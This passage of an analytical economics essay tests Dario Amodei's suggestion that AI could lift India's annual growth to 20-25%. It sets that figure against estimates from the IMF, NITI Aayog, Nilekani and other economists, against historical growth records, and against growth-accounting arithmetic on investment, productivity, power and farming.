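In its *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank is more hopeful about everyone else. It argues that low-cost tools, which it calls "small AI", can bring scarce expertise to millions of people through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It already sees gains in medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning for teachers. It also warns that countries have to adapt imported AI tools to local languages, institutions and data. India has more people able to do that work than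 almost any other poor country, which is a stronger reason for optimism than the number of programmers who use Claude.

### Room for catch-up growth

Even after adjusting for purchasing power, income per person is about seven times higher in America than in India. At 25% annual growth, India would need almost nine years to reach the present American level, ignoring population growth. If America grew by 10% a year in the meantime, India would need about 15 years, so it would still be catching up after a decade.

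India could also grow by moving workers out of farming. If nearly half the workforce farms and produces nearly a sixth of the output, the average worker outside farming produces about five times as much as the average farm worker. Suppose half of all farm workers moved to other jobs over ten years and became as productive as the people already doing them, while output per farm worker stayed the same. India's output would rise by a third, or just under 3% a year. India has never moved workers out of farming that quickly, and AI would have to help create the jobs.

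But room for catch-up growth doesn't set India apart, since most of sub-Saharan Africa is poorer and has even more of it. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, another IMF working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) argue that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on access to it than on their capacity to use new knowledge productively. They point out that a technology can spread widely without closing the productivity gap. Mobile phones, for example, reached almost every poor country, but most of those countries stayed poor.

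If Imam and Temple are right, Amodei's case depends mainly on India's technical ability, because that ability could turn room for growth into growth. India's engineers have shown that they can build systems that reach hundreds of millions of people. Aadhaar made it easier for those people to prove their identity, and UPI made it easier for them to pay. But to bring growth near 20%, AI would have to make the same people several times more productive at work, and most of them don't work at a computer.

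## How the figure was received, and what others expected of AI in India

Nilekani was the first to respond to Amodei's figure, almost at once. Matthan asked how governments could unlock the growth "that Dario dreams of". In the Digital Watch transcript, Nilekani replied that he didn't know "about 25 and all that", then said, "If I get 10, I'll be happy."

He didn't dispute Amodei's reasons or explain where his own number came from. The 10% growth he hoped for was half the lower end of Amodei's range, though it would still be about three points faster than India's recent rate. His work on Aadhaar gave him the experience to judge Amodei's figure, and Infosys's new partnership with Anthropic gave him some reason to view it favorably.

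Nilekani then turned to what governments should do. He said India needed computing power on a "massive" scale, along with models to run on it. He put most weight on inclusion, meaning that everybody must benefit. He said people should be able to talk to a computer in their own dialect, mixing English, Hindi and Tamil as they please. They should also have working agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks for the user, because agents hide the complicated part. He promised "truly transformative applications" within two to three years, but gave no estimate of how much growth all this would bring.

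Nilekani had been more worried earlier in the session. He said there would be a backlash if AI gave people only deepfakes and higher power bills. Blue-collar resentment had led to the "train wreck of globalization", he said, and white-collar resentment could do the same to AI. Voice&Data and Singh both attributed the comparison with globalisation to Amodei, but in the transcript Nilekani makes it.

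Eleven months before the summit, Nilekani set a lower goal. He told the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign-policy conference in New Delhi, that India could already grow at 6% and that "a few sets of reforms" could take it to 8%. The headline of ThePrint's *India's strength's been using technology for masses* (2025) attributes the 8% to AI, but most of the reforms he described were older ideas. He wanted to let people use their own financial data to get loans, make land easier to sell or borrow against, and reduce the rules for businesses.

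His number rose by two percentage points in less than a year. He may have become more hopeful about AI, or he may just have picked a round number in reply to a much larger one. Ten years of growth at 10% would leave India's economy about 20% larger than ten years at 8%.

### The IMF's 0.8 points

Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director of the IMF, spoke at the summit the same day. According to the IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026), she said AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to the world's annual growth. The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) had forecast world growth of 3.3% for the year, so adding the full 0.8 points would raise it to about 4.1%.

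Her number matches the top of a range in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2024), published in April of that year. The IMF's economists had used growth accounting, which splits growth into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity (TFP), the output a country gets from each combined unit of the two. For 2030 they projected:

0.2 (labour) + 1.7 (capital) + 0.9 (TFP) = 2.8% world growth

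They then changed one assumption at a time to see how far growth would move from that baseline. Widespread use of AI added between 0.1 and 0.8 points, depending on how widely people adopted it and whether it replaced workers or made them more productive. The economists called these figures indicative because the uncertainty was high.

Better economic policy added more to world growth than AI did. In another scenario, countries closed 15% of the gap between their policies and America's in areas such as competition, trade and finance. Capital and workers then moved to more productive firms, and world growth rose by 1.2 points. In his 2024 essay, Amodei had counted on AI to improve economic policy as well as technology. If AI did both, simply adding the IMF's two figures would give an extra 2 points of world growth.

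The IMF kept the same medium-term range in January 2026, according to a passage quoted by StratNews Global, though AI models had improved enormously in the meantime. It now tied the outcome to how quickly countries adopted AI and how ready they were for it. So the estimate describes a world that makes wide use of AI tools. Amodei was imagining a "country of geniuses" that could do the science itself, a scenario the IMF's range neither covers nor rules out.

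It is also an estimate for the world, and India might gain more or less. The IMF expected India to grow by 6.4% in both 2026 and 2027, and another 0.8 points would make that 7.2%. A more generous calculation would raise India's growth in the same proportion as the world's, by nearly 30%, to about 8.2%.

Georgieva told her audience to expect "countless small wins". A woman in Nagaland, far from any cancer specialist, could get a diagnosis from a photograph of her tumour, and a farmer in arid Kutch could learn which crop to plant and when. But she also warned of "a hollowing out of the middle", in which bots replace young call-centre workers and algorithms replace IT graduates. Amodei had just cited India's technical talent as a reason for record growth. Both could be right if AI made the best engineers far more productive and left many ordinary graduates without work.

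### The government's 8%

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, had published its own estimates in September 2025 in *AI for Viksit Bharat*, named after the government's plan for a "developed India" by 2047. India's output would grow from $3.6 trillion in 2024 to $6.6 trillion in 2035 at the baseline rate of 5.7% a year, or to $8.3 trillion at the government's target of 8%.

NITI Aayog expected AI to close most of that gap:

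| Use of AI | Share of the gap | Points of annual growth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use across industries | 30–35% | 0.7–0.8 |
| Research and development | at least 20–30% | 0.5–0.7 |
| New technology services | 15–20% | 0.3–0.5 |

Together they come to between 1.5 and 2 percentage points a year. NITI Aayog's chief executive, BVR Subrahmanyam, said AI could be "the decisive lever" for reaching 8% growth. Even that may overstate AI's role, since the 5.7% baseline is well below India's recent growth of around 7%. From 7%, India would need only one more point to reach the target.

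Much of the analysis came from the consultancy McKinsey, whose research arm supplied the model of AI adoption. Two McKinsey partners sat on the project's Expert Council, as did Matthan, who advised on its plan to reach 8% growth. Five months later, he asked Nilekani about the growth that Amodei "dreams of".

The largest of the three estimates, for wider use of AI across industries, covers about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities. For each activity, the analysts estimated when AI or robots could match the top quarter of human workers and when using them would make financial sense. From this, they estimated how much of the workforce AI could free in each sector by 2035. They then assumed that the freed workers would find other work in the same sector, producing as much as before or up to 20% less.

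Suppose AI takes over the work of ten people in every hundred. If all ten move to new work and are as productive as before, the sector's output rises by 10%. If they are 20% less productive, it rises by 8%. If none of them finds work, output doesn't rise, because AI is only doing their old work. The estimate depends on India creating new jobs as fast as AI takes over old ones, and on customers buying the extra output.

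On these assumptions, wider use of AI would add $500 billion to $600 billion to India's output in 2035. The model covers technology that existed in 2025 and the progress the analysts expected from it. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it had little reason to keep the estimate low.

Bloomberg Economics reached a similar figure a year later. Its chief economist, Tom Orlik, said in Business Standard's *AI gains may translate into income growth in 5 years for India* (2026) that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to India's annual growth if it helped people do their jobs instead of replacing them. He expected the gains to take three to five years because companies have to rebuild their processes around the technology. Like Amodei, he saw India's technical skill as an advantage, since its IT firms already do this kind of work for others. He expected little immediate effect on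 farming.

Orlik also assessed AI task by task, so his agreement with NITI Aayog is weaker evidence than if he had used an unrelated method. A supporter of Amodei could fairly object that a list of today's tasks leaves out inventions, such as new medicines or cheaper energy, that would create new output. NITI Aayog's second item, which includes drug discovery and software-heavy cars, covers some of this and has no stated upper limit. But it would have to contribute more than twenty times its minimum to bring India's annual growth to 20%.

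The government's economists were more guarded in January 2026, three weeks before the summit. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, their chapter of India's Economic Survey, opens with a summary that sets out a strategy but gives no growth rate. They argued that India is short of capital, computing power and energy, so it should build modest systems for particular sectors and leave the race for the largest models to others. Nilekani had put "massive compute" first on his list, but the Survey's economists thought scale for its own sake was "neither efficient nor necessary".

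The economists also worried about how fast firms would adopt AI. Very fast adoption might raise output while workers lost jobs more quickly than the economy could create new ones, but firms that waited could get stuck at low productivity. They wanted India to pace the spread of AI so that it would help workers more than it replaced them.

To look for early signs of trouble, they studied American employment in professional, business and information services between March 2016 and July 2025. After December 2022, when tools like ChatGPT were becoming popular, a given rise in output came with a smaller rise in jobs than before. They found no such change in the rest of the private sector. They said this didn't prove AI was the cause, and the period also included the recovery from the pandemic, which may have affected office work differently from other work.

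A government that slowed AI down to protect jobs would give up some growth, at least for a while. To reach Amodei's figure, India would probably have to adopt AI about as fast as it could.

### What India needs by 2047

The government's long-term goal requires annual growth of much less than 20%. Arvind Panagariya, an economist at Columbia University and the founding head of NITI Aayog, worked out the necessary rate at a World Bank conference in July 2025. He defined a developed country as one that the bank classes as high-income. In 2024 that meant an income of about $14,000 per person, while India's was $2,740.

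To get from one to the other in the 23 years to 2047, income per person has to grow by

(14,000 / 2,740)^(1/23) − 1 ≈ 7.3% a year

In a calculation that doesn't involve AI, Panagariya added 0.6% for population growth, which he thought was probably too high, and arrived at growth of 7.9% a year for the whole economy. He argued in the World Bank's *A Fireside Chat with Indermit S. Gill and Arvind Panagariya* (2025) that India could manage this because it had averaged 7.8% over the two decades from 2003.

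His rates are in dollars adjusted for American inflation, so they aren't directly comparable with India's usual growth figures, which are in rupees. As a poor country grows richer, its prices tend to rise towards those of rich countries and its currency gains value in real terms, so its economy grows faster in dollars than at home. If the rupee gained 1% a year in this way, growth of about 6.8% at home would meet the goal.

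The effect can also disappear for years. India's economy grew by 10% a year in real dollars between 2003 and 2018, but by only 1.9% a year in the next six years, which included a banking crisis and the pandemic. Panagariya's 7.8% is the average across both periods. His target will look easy to anyone who expects fewer crises, but harder to those who expect the rupee to stay weak.

Given Panagariya's figures for starting income and population growth, and no appreciation of the rupee, India would become a high-income country in about 18 years at Nilekani's 10% growth rate, a little over nine years at Amodei's 20%, and about seven and a half years at his 25%. India could therefore grow more than ten percentage points slower than the low end of Amodei's range and still reach its national goal on time.

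### Replies to the 25%

Few people responded to the figure directly. Apart from Nilekani, no named economist or Indian official seems to have defended or attacked it in print. One reason may be that Amodei offered neither a date nor a calculation.

Reporters mostly repeated his reasons without testing them. Outlook Business put "Huge Upside for Economic Growth" in its headline. Business Today wrote that the session "felt more like a Sci-Fi future than a tech panel", which could be admiration or doubt. Voice&Data described Nilekani as "more cautious" than Amodei, and Singh called him "characteristically focused on execution", but neither said which man was right.

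Nilekani has long wanted India to become the "use case capital of the world", a leader in finding practical uses for AI. An article in Tech Policy Press, written before the summit, objected that this way of talking turned the poor into a market and a source of data, though few of the applications had been tested. The same objection could apply to Amodei's figure, which depends on AI raising poor people's incomes, because there is still little evidence that it does.

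The fullest reply to Amodei came in September 2026 and was about rich countries. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) respond to his statement, in his February interview with the New York Times, that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and accept that its abilities are exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 or 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

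Moll and Imas think growth that fast is possible in theory but would require several conditions to hold at once. For example, AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things it had automated. Both conditions look harder to meet in India, where so many people farm and most families have little to spend. But India can also grow by catching up with richer countries, which Moll and Imas don't address.

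They suggest asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years before guessing its growth rate. Most people would find it remarkable if America became twice as rich in that time, yet this takes growth of only 4.7% a year. At 25% a year, India's output would grow 28-fold in 15 years, from $3.9 trillion in 2024 to about $111 trillion, which is roughly what the world produced in 2024. At 20%, it would reach $60 trillion.

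Forecasts for America are just as far apart. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in October that one internal model projected American output of nearly $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026). Academic estimates in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* range from a 0.71% productivity gain over a decade to 18% annual growth.

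The figures for India and the world are easy to confuse, because some are total growth rates and others are only the part that AI would add.

| Whose figure | What it measures | Period | AI assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | India's total growth: 20–25%, as a possibility | Not stated | Probably "powerful AI", in a world that handles it well |
| Nilekani, 2026 | India's total growth: 10%, as a hope | Not stated | Agents that work in everyday language and reach everyone |
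| Nilekani, 2025 | India's total growth: 8%, as a goal | Not stated | AI for public use, alongside reforms |
| NITI Aayog | India's total growth: 8%, with AI adding about 1.5–2 points | 2024–2035 | Existing technology and its expected progress |
| Orlik | AI's addition to India's growth: up to 0.9 points | Gains in three to five years | Tools that help workers keep their jobs |
| IMF | AI's addition to world growth: 0.1–0.8 points | Medium term, around 2030 | Widely used tools that help or replace workers |
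| Panagariya | India's total growth needed for high income: 7.9%, in real dollars | 2024–2047 | None |
| Moll and Imas | Total growth in rich countries: 4–5%, as a baseline | Next 10–15 years | Very capable AI that spreads slowly |

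## What growth of 25% a year would require

Several countries have grown by more than 25% in a single year, and at least three have averaged more than 20% for five years or longer, so Amodei wasn't quite right when he told his New Delhi audience that growth of 20 or 25% was "unknown anywhere in the world". But the three countries that sustained such growth did so by pumping oil, and together they had far fewer people than the city of Delhi.

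### Countries that have grown that fast

The highest single-year growth rates mostly follow disasters. Macau, the Chinese gambling centre, lost 54.3% of its output in 2020, when the pandemic kept visitors away. In 2023 it grew by 80.5%, according to Global Finance, but was still about a fifth smaller than in 2019. Libya's economy shrank by 50.3% during the civil war of 2011 and grew by 86.8% the next year, which left it 7% below its pre-war size. The World Bank data in Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of Libya* (2024) also include growth of 153.5% in 2021, after a fall of 58.3%.

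Ireland's record growth in 2015 was largely an effect of accounting. Its statistics office first reported growth of 26.3%, which the economist Paul Krugman called "leprechaun economics", and later revised the figure to 24.6%. Multinational companies had moved valuable assets onto their Irish books for tax reasons, so the profits counted as Irish output although little had changed in Ireland itself.

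The oil booms are harder to dismiss. Guyana, on the north coast of South America, began producing oil in December 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Guyana’s oil-driven economy has seen the world’s fastest growth*. Its economy grew by 43.5% in 2020 and 20.1% in 2021. *The world’s fastest growing economy* (Rosales and Suarez, 2023) reported that growth reached 62.4% in 2022, the highest in the world. The World Bank gives 33.8% for 2023 and 43.8% for 2024. These figures average 40% a year over five years, and the bank expects growth of more than 20% again in both 2027 and 2028. Guyana's non-oil economy also grew by 12 to 14% a year between 2023 and 2025, though oil money presumably paid for much of that.

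Equatorial Guinea, in central Africa, kept up a similar pace for longer. Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025* shows the economy growing by more than 10% in every year from 1992 to 2005, and by 150% in 1997. Output per person rose from $546 in 1994 to $9,209 in 2004, after inflation, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*. That is an average of 33% a year, faster than the 20 to 25% Amodei suggested for India.

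The first oil boom in Libya, then a poor country, may be the closest match to Amodei's figure. Libya's economy grew by an average of 22.6% a year in the ten years to 1970, which is within his range of 20 to 25%. Output per person rose over the same period from $2,818 to $15,460 in 2010 dollars, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Libyan Arab Jamahiriya*.

Neither country kept all of its gains. By 2024, output per person in Equatorial Guinea had fallen 61% from its 2008 peak. Libya's output per person was about the same in 2025 as in 1965.

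These cases give some reason for optimism, since they show that a new source of wealth can transform a poor economy within ten years. But foreign companies brought the drilling equipment and expertise, and buyers for the oil already existed. The producers were also small enough to sell everything they pumped without lowering the world price much. India's GDP was $3.96 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for India*, so growth of 25% would mean nearly $1 trillion of extra output in the first year, dozens of times the size of Guyana's whole economy.

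### The record of large countries

No large economy has ever come close to growing 20% a year for a whole decade. The table uses World Bank data, which start in 1961. The figures come from Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China*, *GDP Growth of Japan* and *GDP Growth of India* (all 2026), and, for South Korea's best year, CEIC's *South Korea Gross Domestic Product*.

| Country | Best single year | Best decade (average per year) |
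|---|---|---|
| China | 19.3% (1970) | 10.7% (2002–11) |
| South Korea | 14.8% (1973) | about 11% (late 1960s to late 1970s) |
| Japan | 12.9% (1968) | 10.4% (1961–69, nine years) |
| India | 9.7% (2021) | 7.0% (2009–18) |

Japan's entry covers only nine years because the series shows growth of 0.4% in 1970, in the middle of a boom. That figure probably reflects a break in the data.

Even the best single years overstate some of these countries' underlying growth, because they include recovery from earlier declines. China's economy had shrunk in 1967 and 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, so part of its growth in 1970 was recovery. Its best year since market reforms began in 1978 was 1984, at 15.2%. India's economy shrank by 5.8% in the year of the first pandemic lockdowns, and its record growth came the following year.

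In China's best decade, its output multiplied by 2.8. Growth of 20% a year, the bottom of Amodei's range, would multiply India's output by 6.2 in a decade, more than twice China's multiple. Growth of 25% a year would multiply it by 9.3.

India's economic growth has accelerated slowly. It averaged 5.7% a year in the 1980s and 7.7% in the four years to March 2026, according to *Perspectives on India's Growth*, a lecture from India's central bank that the Bank for International Settlements republished. By the lecture's estimate, the long-run acceleration is 0.03 percentage points a year. At that pace, India's growth rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points per decade.

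### What ten years would do to incomes

Arvind Panagariya puts India's income per person in 2024 at $2,740. The table shows how it would grow at three rates, in 2024 dollars and ignoring population growth.

| Growth per year | Income per person after ten years | Years to reach $33,000 | Years to reach $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $5,400 | 37 | 49 |
| 20% | $17,000 | 14 | 18 |
| 25% | $25,500 | 11 | 15 |

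The $33,000 figure is roughly South Korea's income per person in 2024, taken from Panagariya's talk in the World Bank transcript. The $75,000 figure is the American one Amodei used in his 2024 essay. With 25% annual growth, India could reach South Korea's current income per person by the time a child born in 2026 starts secondary school, whereas with 7% growth that child would be 37.

If India's population grew by 0.6% a year, as Panagariya assumed, the ten-year incomes would be about 6% lower.

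### Where the growth would have to come from

Growth accounting, the method behind the IMF's projection for 2030, can show how much of the 25% capital and labour could supply and how much they would leave to TFP. A common version of the formula is

g(Y) = g(TFP) + 0.4 g(K) + 0.6 g(L)

where g means the yearly growth rate, Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, roads and so on) and L is labour. The weights are the rough shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. If capital grows by 10% and nothing else changes, output grows by 4%.

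To use the formula for India, suppose that it invests 32% of its GDP, that its capital is worth three years' output, that 5% of this capital wears out each year and that the workforce grows by 1%. These are round numbers, chosen to resemble India's economy, and not official estimates. Capital then grows by

g(K) = 0.32 / 3 − 0.05 ≈ 5.7% a year

Capital contributes 0.4 × 5.7 = 2.3 points of growth and labour contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. For the economy to grow by 25% a year, TFP has to contribute the other 22 points.

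India's TFP has never grown at anything close to 22% a year. According to FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for India*, which uses the Penn World Table, an international database of economic statistics, it grew by about 0.8% a year between 2003 and 2023. Its best ten years since the series began in 1954 were 1959 to 1969, when it grew by 2.2% a year. Between 1954 and 2023, it rose by 60% in total. At 22% a year, it would rise that much in less than two and a half years.

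The comparison is a little unfair, because the simple formula overstates TFP growth. Applied to growth of 7%, it leaves 4.1 points for TFP, about five times the Penn World Table's figure. The database counts improvements in workers' education separately, while the formula leaves them in TFP, and India's capital has probably been growing faster than 5.7% a year. The required increase in TFP growth is a safer measure. With investment and labour as they are, going from 7% to 25% means adding 18 points to TFP growth, however fast TFP is growing now.

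The IMF's *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India's Productivity* (2026) reports simulations in which AI could raise total factor productivity in Asia's emerging economies, including India, by a total of 0.3 to 3 percentage points over ten years, or at most about 0.3 points a year. The simulations adjust for how prepared each country is for AI and how exposed its work is to it. Like the IMF's estimate for the world, they don't model AI as capable as the "country of geniuses" Amodei describes.

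India could ask less of TFP by investing more. If capital grew as fast as output, at 25% a year, it would contribute 10 points instead of 2.3, and TFP would have to rise by about 14%. But India would then have to add a quarter to its capital every year as well as replace what wears out:

investment ÷ GDP = (0.25 + 0.05) × 3 = 90%

| Growth per year | TFP growth needed if investment stays at 32% of GDP | TFP growth needed if capital keeps pace | Investment needed for capital to keep pace |
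|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 36% of GDP |
| 10% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 45% of GDP |
| 20% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 75% of GDP |
| 25% | 22.1% | 14.4% | 90% of GDP |

The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. An exact calculation for 25% growth lowers the two TFP figures slightly, to 21.5% and 13.6%. The row for 10% can be usefully checked against China, which invested around 45% of its GDP at the height of its boom.

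A country that invests 90% of its GDP has 10% left for everything else, including food, clothes, schools and doctors. India now has about 68% left. If it raised investment to 90% and paid for it all itself, total consumption would initially fall by about 85% and take more than eight years of 25% growth to recover. An elected government that tried this would almost certainly lose power.

Foreigners could pay for some of it, but the gap between 32 and 90% is 58% of GDP, or about $2.3 trillion in the first year. India's current-account deficit, roughly what the country draws from abroad each year, has averaged between 0.5 and 2.2% of GDP in each decade since 1990, according to the BIS lecture.

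The first route, with investment at 32%, gets somewhat easier over time. As output grows, the same 32% buys more capital, which adds more to growth. By the tenth year of 25% growth, TFP would need to grow by about 16% instead of 22%. India would then be using less than half as much capital per rupee of output as it does today. This growth would have to come mainly from using machines and buildings much better, and AI would have to help most with that.

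### Could one industry do it?

Software is the obvious candidate, since it is the Indian industry where AI has spread furthest. Suppose software and related services make up about 7.5% of GDP and the rest of the economy goes on growing at 7%. National growth has to rise by 18 points, all of it from software:

18 / 7.5 = 2.4, or an extra 240%

On top of its normal 7%, the software industry would therefore have to grow to about three and a half times its size in one year. By the second year it would be about a fifth of the economy, so it would need only about an extra 87%.

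But if this went on for ten years, India's software industry would be 100 times its current size. It would produce about $30 trillion a year at today's prices, roughly as much as the American economy, and make up 80% of India's GDP. Someone would have to buy all that software, and the foreign customers who already buy much of India's software would have their own AI writing code.

Prices would also fall. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that keeps reinvesting its profits in making more pizza. Eventually its customers have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and knowing how to make pizza cheaply doesn't help much with those. When one product becomes abundant, people spend their money on whatever is still scarce, so the fast-growing industry becomes a smaller share of the economy. The essay is about growth of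 30% a year in the world economy. It predicts that AI will speed growth up dramatically but describes a sustained 30% as hard to imagine. The argument also applies to India, where most of what people need is not software.

Growth of 25% would have to reach most of the economy, including manufacturing. Indian manufacturing grew 5.5% a year in the four years to March 2026, according to the BIS lecture. In its best year since 1990, leaving out the pandemic, it grew 17.8%. It would have to exceed that rate by about seven percentage points every year.

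### Power, buildings and crops

Software can spread in a day, but factories need electricity to run. If India's power supply grew as fast as its output, ten years of 25% growth would make it about nine times as large. India might need less than that, since a richer economy can shift towards services and use power more efficiently. But even if power use grew only half as fast as output, it would more than triple over the decade.

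China's power generation roughly tripled in its best decade, when its economic output grew 2.8-fold. India would need to match that increase in electricity while getting more than three times as much growth out of it. Solar farms often go up within a year or two, but transmission lines take longer and have to cross a lot of people's land. AI's own demand for power is less of an obstacle than demand from trains or air conditioners, because Indians can use models that run on servers abroad.

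Construction would be a bigger problem if capital had to keep pace with output. India would have to double its stock of houses, roads, ports and factories about every three years. Its yearly investment would almost triple at once and be 26 times today's level after ten years. India has become good at building. Panagariya, who toured every state as chairman of a government commission, told his World Bank audience that the country had more than doubled its number of airports since he worked at NITI Aayog from 2015 to 2017, and he called the change in its roads "just phenomenal". But doubling the number of airports took most of a decade, and that is among the fastest building India has done.

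AI could help by designing buildings, planning routes and finding mistakes before the concrete sets. It would do less to shorten the wait for land and permits or ease the shortage of skilled builders, unless governments changed their rules and robots took over much of the physical work.

Farming has the hardest limits because crops take a season to grow and India already farms most of the land it can. According to the BIS lecture, farm output grew by 4.2% a year in the four years to March 2026 and has not grown by more than 10% in any year since 1990. Farming makes up about a sixth of GDP, so if it continued to grow at about 4%, the rest of the economy would have to grow by about 29% in the first year for GDP to grow by 25%.

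Slow growth on farms would have less effect on total growth each year, because farming would shrink to 2 or 3% of GDP within a decade. But if farmers stayed on the land while everyone else grew nine or ten times richer, India would have a divided economy much like the one Amodei described at Davos as a nightmare. To avoid that, farmers would have to move into other work much faster than Indian farmers ever have, and their new jobs would need buildings and equipment too.

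### How AI could change the sums

The best reply to this argument is that its ratios come from an economy without powerful AI. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted modern growth from the cost of horses. If AI changed how much capital a business needs, or how much of its work requires people, the numbers above would change a great deal.

The 90% figure depends on the assumption that capital is worth three years' output. AI might lower that ratio by letting factories run all night, keeping trucks full on the way back and helping hospitals treat more patients with the same scanners. If India needed half as much capital for each rupee of output, the investment required for 25% growth would fall to (0.25 + 0.05) × 1.5 = 45% of GDP, about the share China has invested.

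Robots could change the other part of the formula. If machines did most of the work, the weight on capital might rise from 0.4 to, say, 0.8, and the weight on labour would fall to 0.2. With capital growing at 25%, TFP would then have to rise by

25 − 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.8% a year

That is still more than twice the growth rate of India's best decade, but it's no longer absurd. Some economists model an extreme case in which AI replaces labour entirely and growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines.

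India's economy could in theory grow by 25% a year while investing about as much as China did and raising its total factor productivity by about 5% a year. But India would first have to double the output it gets from each unit of capital and automate most of its work. Those changes would be among the largest in economic history, and most people in India don't yet use AI at work.

The machines might also need replacing sooner. A road or a dam lasts for decades, but the chips that run AI may be out of date in about five years, which means replacing 20% of them annually. If all of India's capital had to be replaced at that rate, the 45% would become (0.25 + 0.20) × 1.5 = 67.5%. India would also own longer-lasting capital, so the true figure would be lower, but an economy built on AI hardware would still spend a lot on replacing it.

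A defender of Amodei could also say that GDP is the wrong measure. It tends to miss things that are free or that people value far more than they pay for. If a farmer gets good advice from a free AI service, GDP rises only if the harvest does. If AI helps a doctor cure a child of tuberculosis with a cheap drug, GDP includes the price of the drug and perhaps, years later, the child's wages, but not what the cure was worth to the family. GDP could even fall if people stopped paying for treatment they no longer needed. Statisticians have no good way to price a service that nobody pays for or that didn't exist the year before.

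This is a serious point, particularly for Amodei, who discussed medicine before growth in his New Delhi answer. AI could make Indians much healthier and better informed while official growth stayed near 7%. That would be wonderful for India, but it would not be the 20 to 25% growth he suggested. He gave a growth rate and compared it with other countries' growth rates, so GDP is the right measure for judging it.

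## Whether AI would speed up catch-up growth or undercut it

Amodei expected AI to do more for India than for rich countries, partly because India has so much catching up to do. But poor countries have usually caught up by selling low-wage labor, and AI may come to do much of that work for less.

### How poor countries have caught up

A poor country usually starts with more farm workers than it needs, so the harvest barely shrinks when some of them leave. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes such an economy with two sectors, one with low productivity and surplus labour and the other with high productivity and too few workers. The country grows by moving people from the first to the second.

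In South Korea, and later in China, companies built the second sector by buying foreign machines, learning foreign methods and hiring farm workers for somewhat more than they had earned at home. Local people were too poor to buy everything the new factories made, so the companies exported much of it. They used the dollars they earned to buy more machines, and hired more workers to run them.

Low wages kept this going because they left large profits to reinvest. Suppose a factory worker makes $5,000 of goods a year with $15,000 of equipment, and 5% of the equipment wears out annually. If the wage is $1,500 and the owner reinvests everything that is left, the factory and its workforce can grow by

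(5,000 − 1,500 − 750) / 15,000 ≈ 18% a year

Once the spare farm workers run out, employers have to compete for staff. At a wage of $4,000, the same factory could grow by less than 2% a year, but by then its workers would be much better off.

A fall in the price of the goods slows growth just as much, without that benefit. If automated factories abroad halved the price, each worker would produce only $2,500 worth of goods a year, and growth would again drop below 2% with the wage still at $1,500. If the equipment also cost half as much, the factory could still grow by about 8%.

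### Patel's objection and Amodei's answer

Six days before the New Delhi session, Patel raised this problem with Amodei in their published interview. He said poor countries catch up because they have "underutilized labor" that richer countries can supply with capital and know-how. Once labour no longer limits production, he said, "this mechanism no longer works". He asked whether poor countries would then have to rely on philanthropy from whoever AI had made rich.

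Trammell and Patel explain why AI could undercut catch-up growth in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, and workers become more valuable as hammers accumulate, so investors with plenty of capital have a reason to look for spare workers abroad. A robot doesn't need a worker to operate it, so its owner has less reason to send it to a poor country. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell also discusses why catch-up growth could end.

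Amodei replied that philanthropy should play some role, but that growth is stronger when a country generates it at home. He suggested building data centres in Africa, as long as China didn't own them. He also wanted some new AI drug-discovery companies to start in the developing world. He said people would still help found companies and supervise AI models "during the transition", so some of those people should be in poorer countries.

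These are reasonable goals, but Patel had asked what would draw investment to poor countries once cheap labour no longer did. A data centre needs few staff once it is running. If foreigners own it, most of the profit goes abroad, while the country keeps the taxes, rent and income from electricity sales.

Amodei's other suggestions suit India better than they suit most of Africa. India already has a large drug industry and millions of engineers who could supervise AI. But Amodei limited this supervisory role to the transition and mentioned a later point "where humans have no role". His answer therefore addresses much of the objection for India in the near term but little of it after that.

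In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), human thinking limits growth until AI can replace it, and then physical capital becomes the bottleneck. This makes the later period look harder still for India, which would lose the advantage of its large population while its main handicap, a shortage of capital, remained.

AI could also give poor countries more of the know-how they used to import. A textile mill in Bihar that can't afford a dyeing expert could ask an AI model why its colours run. A poor country's labour also stays competitive as long as robots cost more than its workers. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a robot that does one worker's job for $50,000 a year. It would save money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Malawi,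 where the worker costs $2,000.

The same example suggests roughly how long cheap labour might keep its value. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would fall to $3,000, a plausible wage for an Indian factory worker, in about 12 years. If it took three Indian workers to match one robot, the cost would only have to fall to $9,000, which would take about seven years. India could use that time to build factories. Its office workers would have less time, because AI can do their work without a robot.

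### The case for explosive growth

Economists who study AI usually begin with growth worldwide or in rich countries. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100.

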